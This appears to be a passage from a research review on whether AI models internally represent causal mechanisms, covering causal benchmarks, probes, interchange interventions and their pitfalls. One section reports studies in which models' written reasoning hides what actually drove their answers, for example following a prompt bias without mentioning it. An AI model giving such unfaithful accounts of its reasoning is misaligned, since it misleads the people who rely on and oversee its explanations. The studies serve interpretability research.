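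The photographs may matter little here, since common sense is enough to know that an umbrella doesn't cause rain. The language model Vicuna scored 56 percent on VCR-Causal without seeing any pictures, and only LLaVA-1.6 did better. The tests therefore seem to measure how models handle causal wording more than whether they can recognize causes in images. Weng and colleagues found causal expressions in only 0.08 percent of about 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a large training set. This scarcity may explain why models trained on captions do so poorly.

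### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. A tester could do the same with the pendulum by changing "the shadow falls to the left" to "the shadow falls to the right" in the model's reasoning. If the final answer still puts the shadow on the left, the model didn't get it from that sentence. If the answer changes, the model used the sentence, but it might have written the original from memory rather than worked it out.

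In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) hold a written response fixed, add a suggestion to the prompt and measure how the model's probabilities for each next word change. This can reveal where the suggestion affects the reasoning even when the model never mentions it. The same method could show where, if anywhere, a written causal rule affects a model's reasoning about the pendulum. It might also help explain why step-by-step reasoning barely changed the scores in CausalVLBench.

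### Reading variables from activations

To produce a word from a prompt, each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program, often just a weighted sum, used to predict a variable from these numbers. To probe for shadow length, a researcher would record the activations while the network answers many pendulum questions, fit the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest.

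A probe is informative only if the prompt doesn't already give the variable's value. CausalVLBench states the light's position in the prompt, so decoding that position from the activations would show only that the model had encoded the prompt. The prompt doesn't give the shadow's length after the intervention, so decoding that length would be stronger evidence that the model represents the mechanism, especially if its written answer is wrong.

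Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found that models can answer causal text questions wrongly even when a probe can recover the right answer from inside the model. They gave eight models 80 yes-or-no CLadder questions set in worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered 35 to 52.5 percent correctly. A probe fitted only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the right answer at least 96.9 percent of the time in every model.

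They then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information the probe detects. Each question had a counterpart with cause and effect swapped, and the model normally responded differently to the two. Removing the relevant component from the activations reduced that difference by 96 percent, while removing a random component had almost no effect. But increasing the relevant component barely changed the model's answers.

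Copying all the activations at the last word of a matching commonsense question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers. But these activations came from near the end of the network, so copying them may just have carried over the other question's answer.

A variable can also be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with copying activations in image models trained to count objects, and finds that either method can detect a variable where the other does not.

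### Swapping one variable between runs

In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and colleagues treat a neural network as a detailed causal model and ask whether a simpler causal model describes it. Their main test is the interchange intervention, which copies the activations for a variable from one run of the network into another.

Suppose a model answers pendulum questions that give exact settings. In the base run, the pendulum hangs at 0 and the question moves the light from 110 to 100. In the source run, the pendulum hangs at −40 and the question moves the light from 100 to 60, low on the right. The test has four steps:

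1. Run the source question and save the activations thought to represent the new light position.
2. Start the base question again from the beginning.
3. When the network reaches the same place, replace its activations there with the saved ones, then let it finish.
4. Compare its answer with what the pendulum equations predict for the base pendulum and the source light.

| Run | Pendulum angle | New light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
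|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 100 | 3 | 10 |
| Source | −40 | 60 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Base with the source's light | 0 | 60 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

If the activations represent the light, the predicted shadow length should become 6.9 and the pendulum should stay at 0. Both original runs predict a shadow of length 3, so the network can't have copied 6.9 from either answer. If the network gives the source run's entire answer, the swap transferred more than information about the light. If the answer doesn't change, the network either doesn't use those activations for the answer or has the same information elsewhere.

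Researchers repeat this over many pairs of questions and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the full standard, which requires swaps to give the predicted results for every variable in the proposed causal model.

The method could also test abduction in Water Flow. Suppose a glass contains a ball of radius 0.5 and the water level is 2.125, so the water already in the glass contributes 2. With a ball of radius 1, the level would be 3. If the researcher replaces the activations for that contribution with activations from a glass where the water contributes 3, the predicted level should rise to 4. This result would suggest that the model computes the background variable and uses it to predict the level.

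*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that the swap is only an intervention on the network and doesn't by itself justify general claims, such as that a certain layer "encodes location".

Finding the right activations is difficult because a variable is often spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations onto new axes, looking for a rotation that places the variable on just a few of them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers found no group of neurons that stood for "this pair matches", but they found the variable after rotating the activations.

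### When the search creates the structure

A more flexible search can find a causal model in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how activations can be transformed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that the activations preserve all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

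Their experiments show that this happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads the names Kristi and Juana and must then complete a sentence saying whom Kristi gave a mango to. Untrained models with random weights can't do this, yet a flexible transformation reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on them. On the task with two pairs, interchange accuracy on untrained networks was over 80 percent.

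*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the proof but argues that a good explanation must also predict what a network does in new cases. Sutter and colleagues also note that their proof doesn't guarantee the transformation will work on new inputs. A researcher could therefore fit the transformation on one set of pendulum scenes and test it on scenes with different angles or the reversed shadow rule.

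Another reply is to allow only simple transformations such as rotations, but this isn't completely safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a transformation only slightly more flexible than a rotation to look for the "carry the one" step when Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Swaps along the feature they found changed the sums as expected. But removing the whole subspace containing that feature lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly seemed to need the feature.

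They explain that the search had combined two unrelated parts of the activations, one that differs between sums with and without a carry, and another that can raise or lower the answer by ten. A model that copies the factual shadow could produce the same illusion. Its activations would contain the new light position, because it is in the question, and a separate part of them would determine whether the model writes "short" or "medium". A search that combined the two would make the light appear to control the shadow, although the light has no effect on the model's ordinary answers.

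### The closest experiments

Early evidence of internal models came from board games. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a probe could do this with just a weighted sum of the activations if it labelled each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. In both studies, editing the activations to represent a different board changed the moves the model predicted.

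In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use such a state when they learn something new. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions.

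In Newton's law, the gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

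The result shows that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee that a model represents the mechanism, but the original task required little learning about forces. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse that the model could continue from earlier positions. Training that included interventions, such as changing the sun's mass partway through, would have made learning about forces more useful.

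Othello models showed a similar weakness. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one. It seems to have learned enough of the board to choose a legal move, which was all its original training required.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers to answer counterfactual questions about systems of the form y = βx + u. The model is given several pairs of x and y and must predict what y would have been in one of them if x had been different. Like the network trained by Butkus and Kriegeskorte, it has to estimate the weight β and recover the noise u. With enough pairs, it came close to the best possible accuracy. The transformers depended on attention, which moves information between positions in the prompt. A version without it did no better than always guessing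 the average. Recurrent networks, an older design that has no attention, also learned the task, though less accurately, so the task itself doesn't require attention. These comparisons don't show which activations represent u.

Researchers have also copied activations between runs of vision-language models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pairs of pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one. In nine models, copying the activations at every position from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run changed 60 to 84 percent of answers from the color shown to the usual color. Copying only the activations at text positions changed at most 2 percent. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made similar swaps in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 197 pairs of images. These experiments test whether a model uses the image, not whether it can predict the result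 of an intervention.

No published study appears to have used probes or interchange interventions on CausalVLBench's counterfactual task. Outside researchers could try this with Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, whose weights are public, but not with Gemini. If LLaVA-OneVision copies the factual shadow, swapping the activations that encode the light's position should leave its predicted shadow unchanged, unless the search for those activations has combined unrelated parts of the model's activations. If Qwen2.5-VL works out some shadows from the light's position, the swap should change its predictions in those cases.
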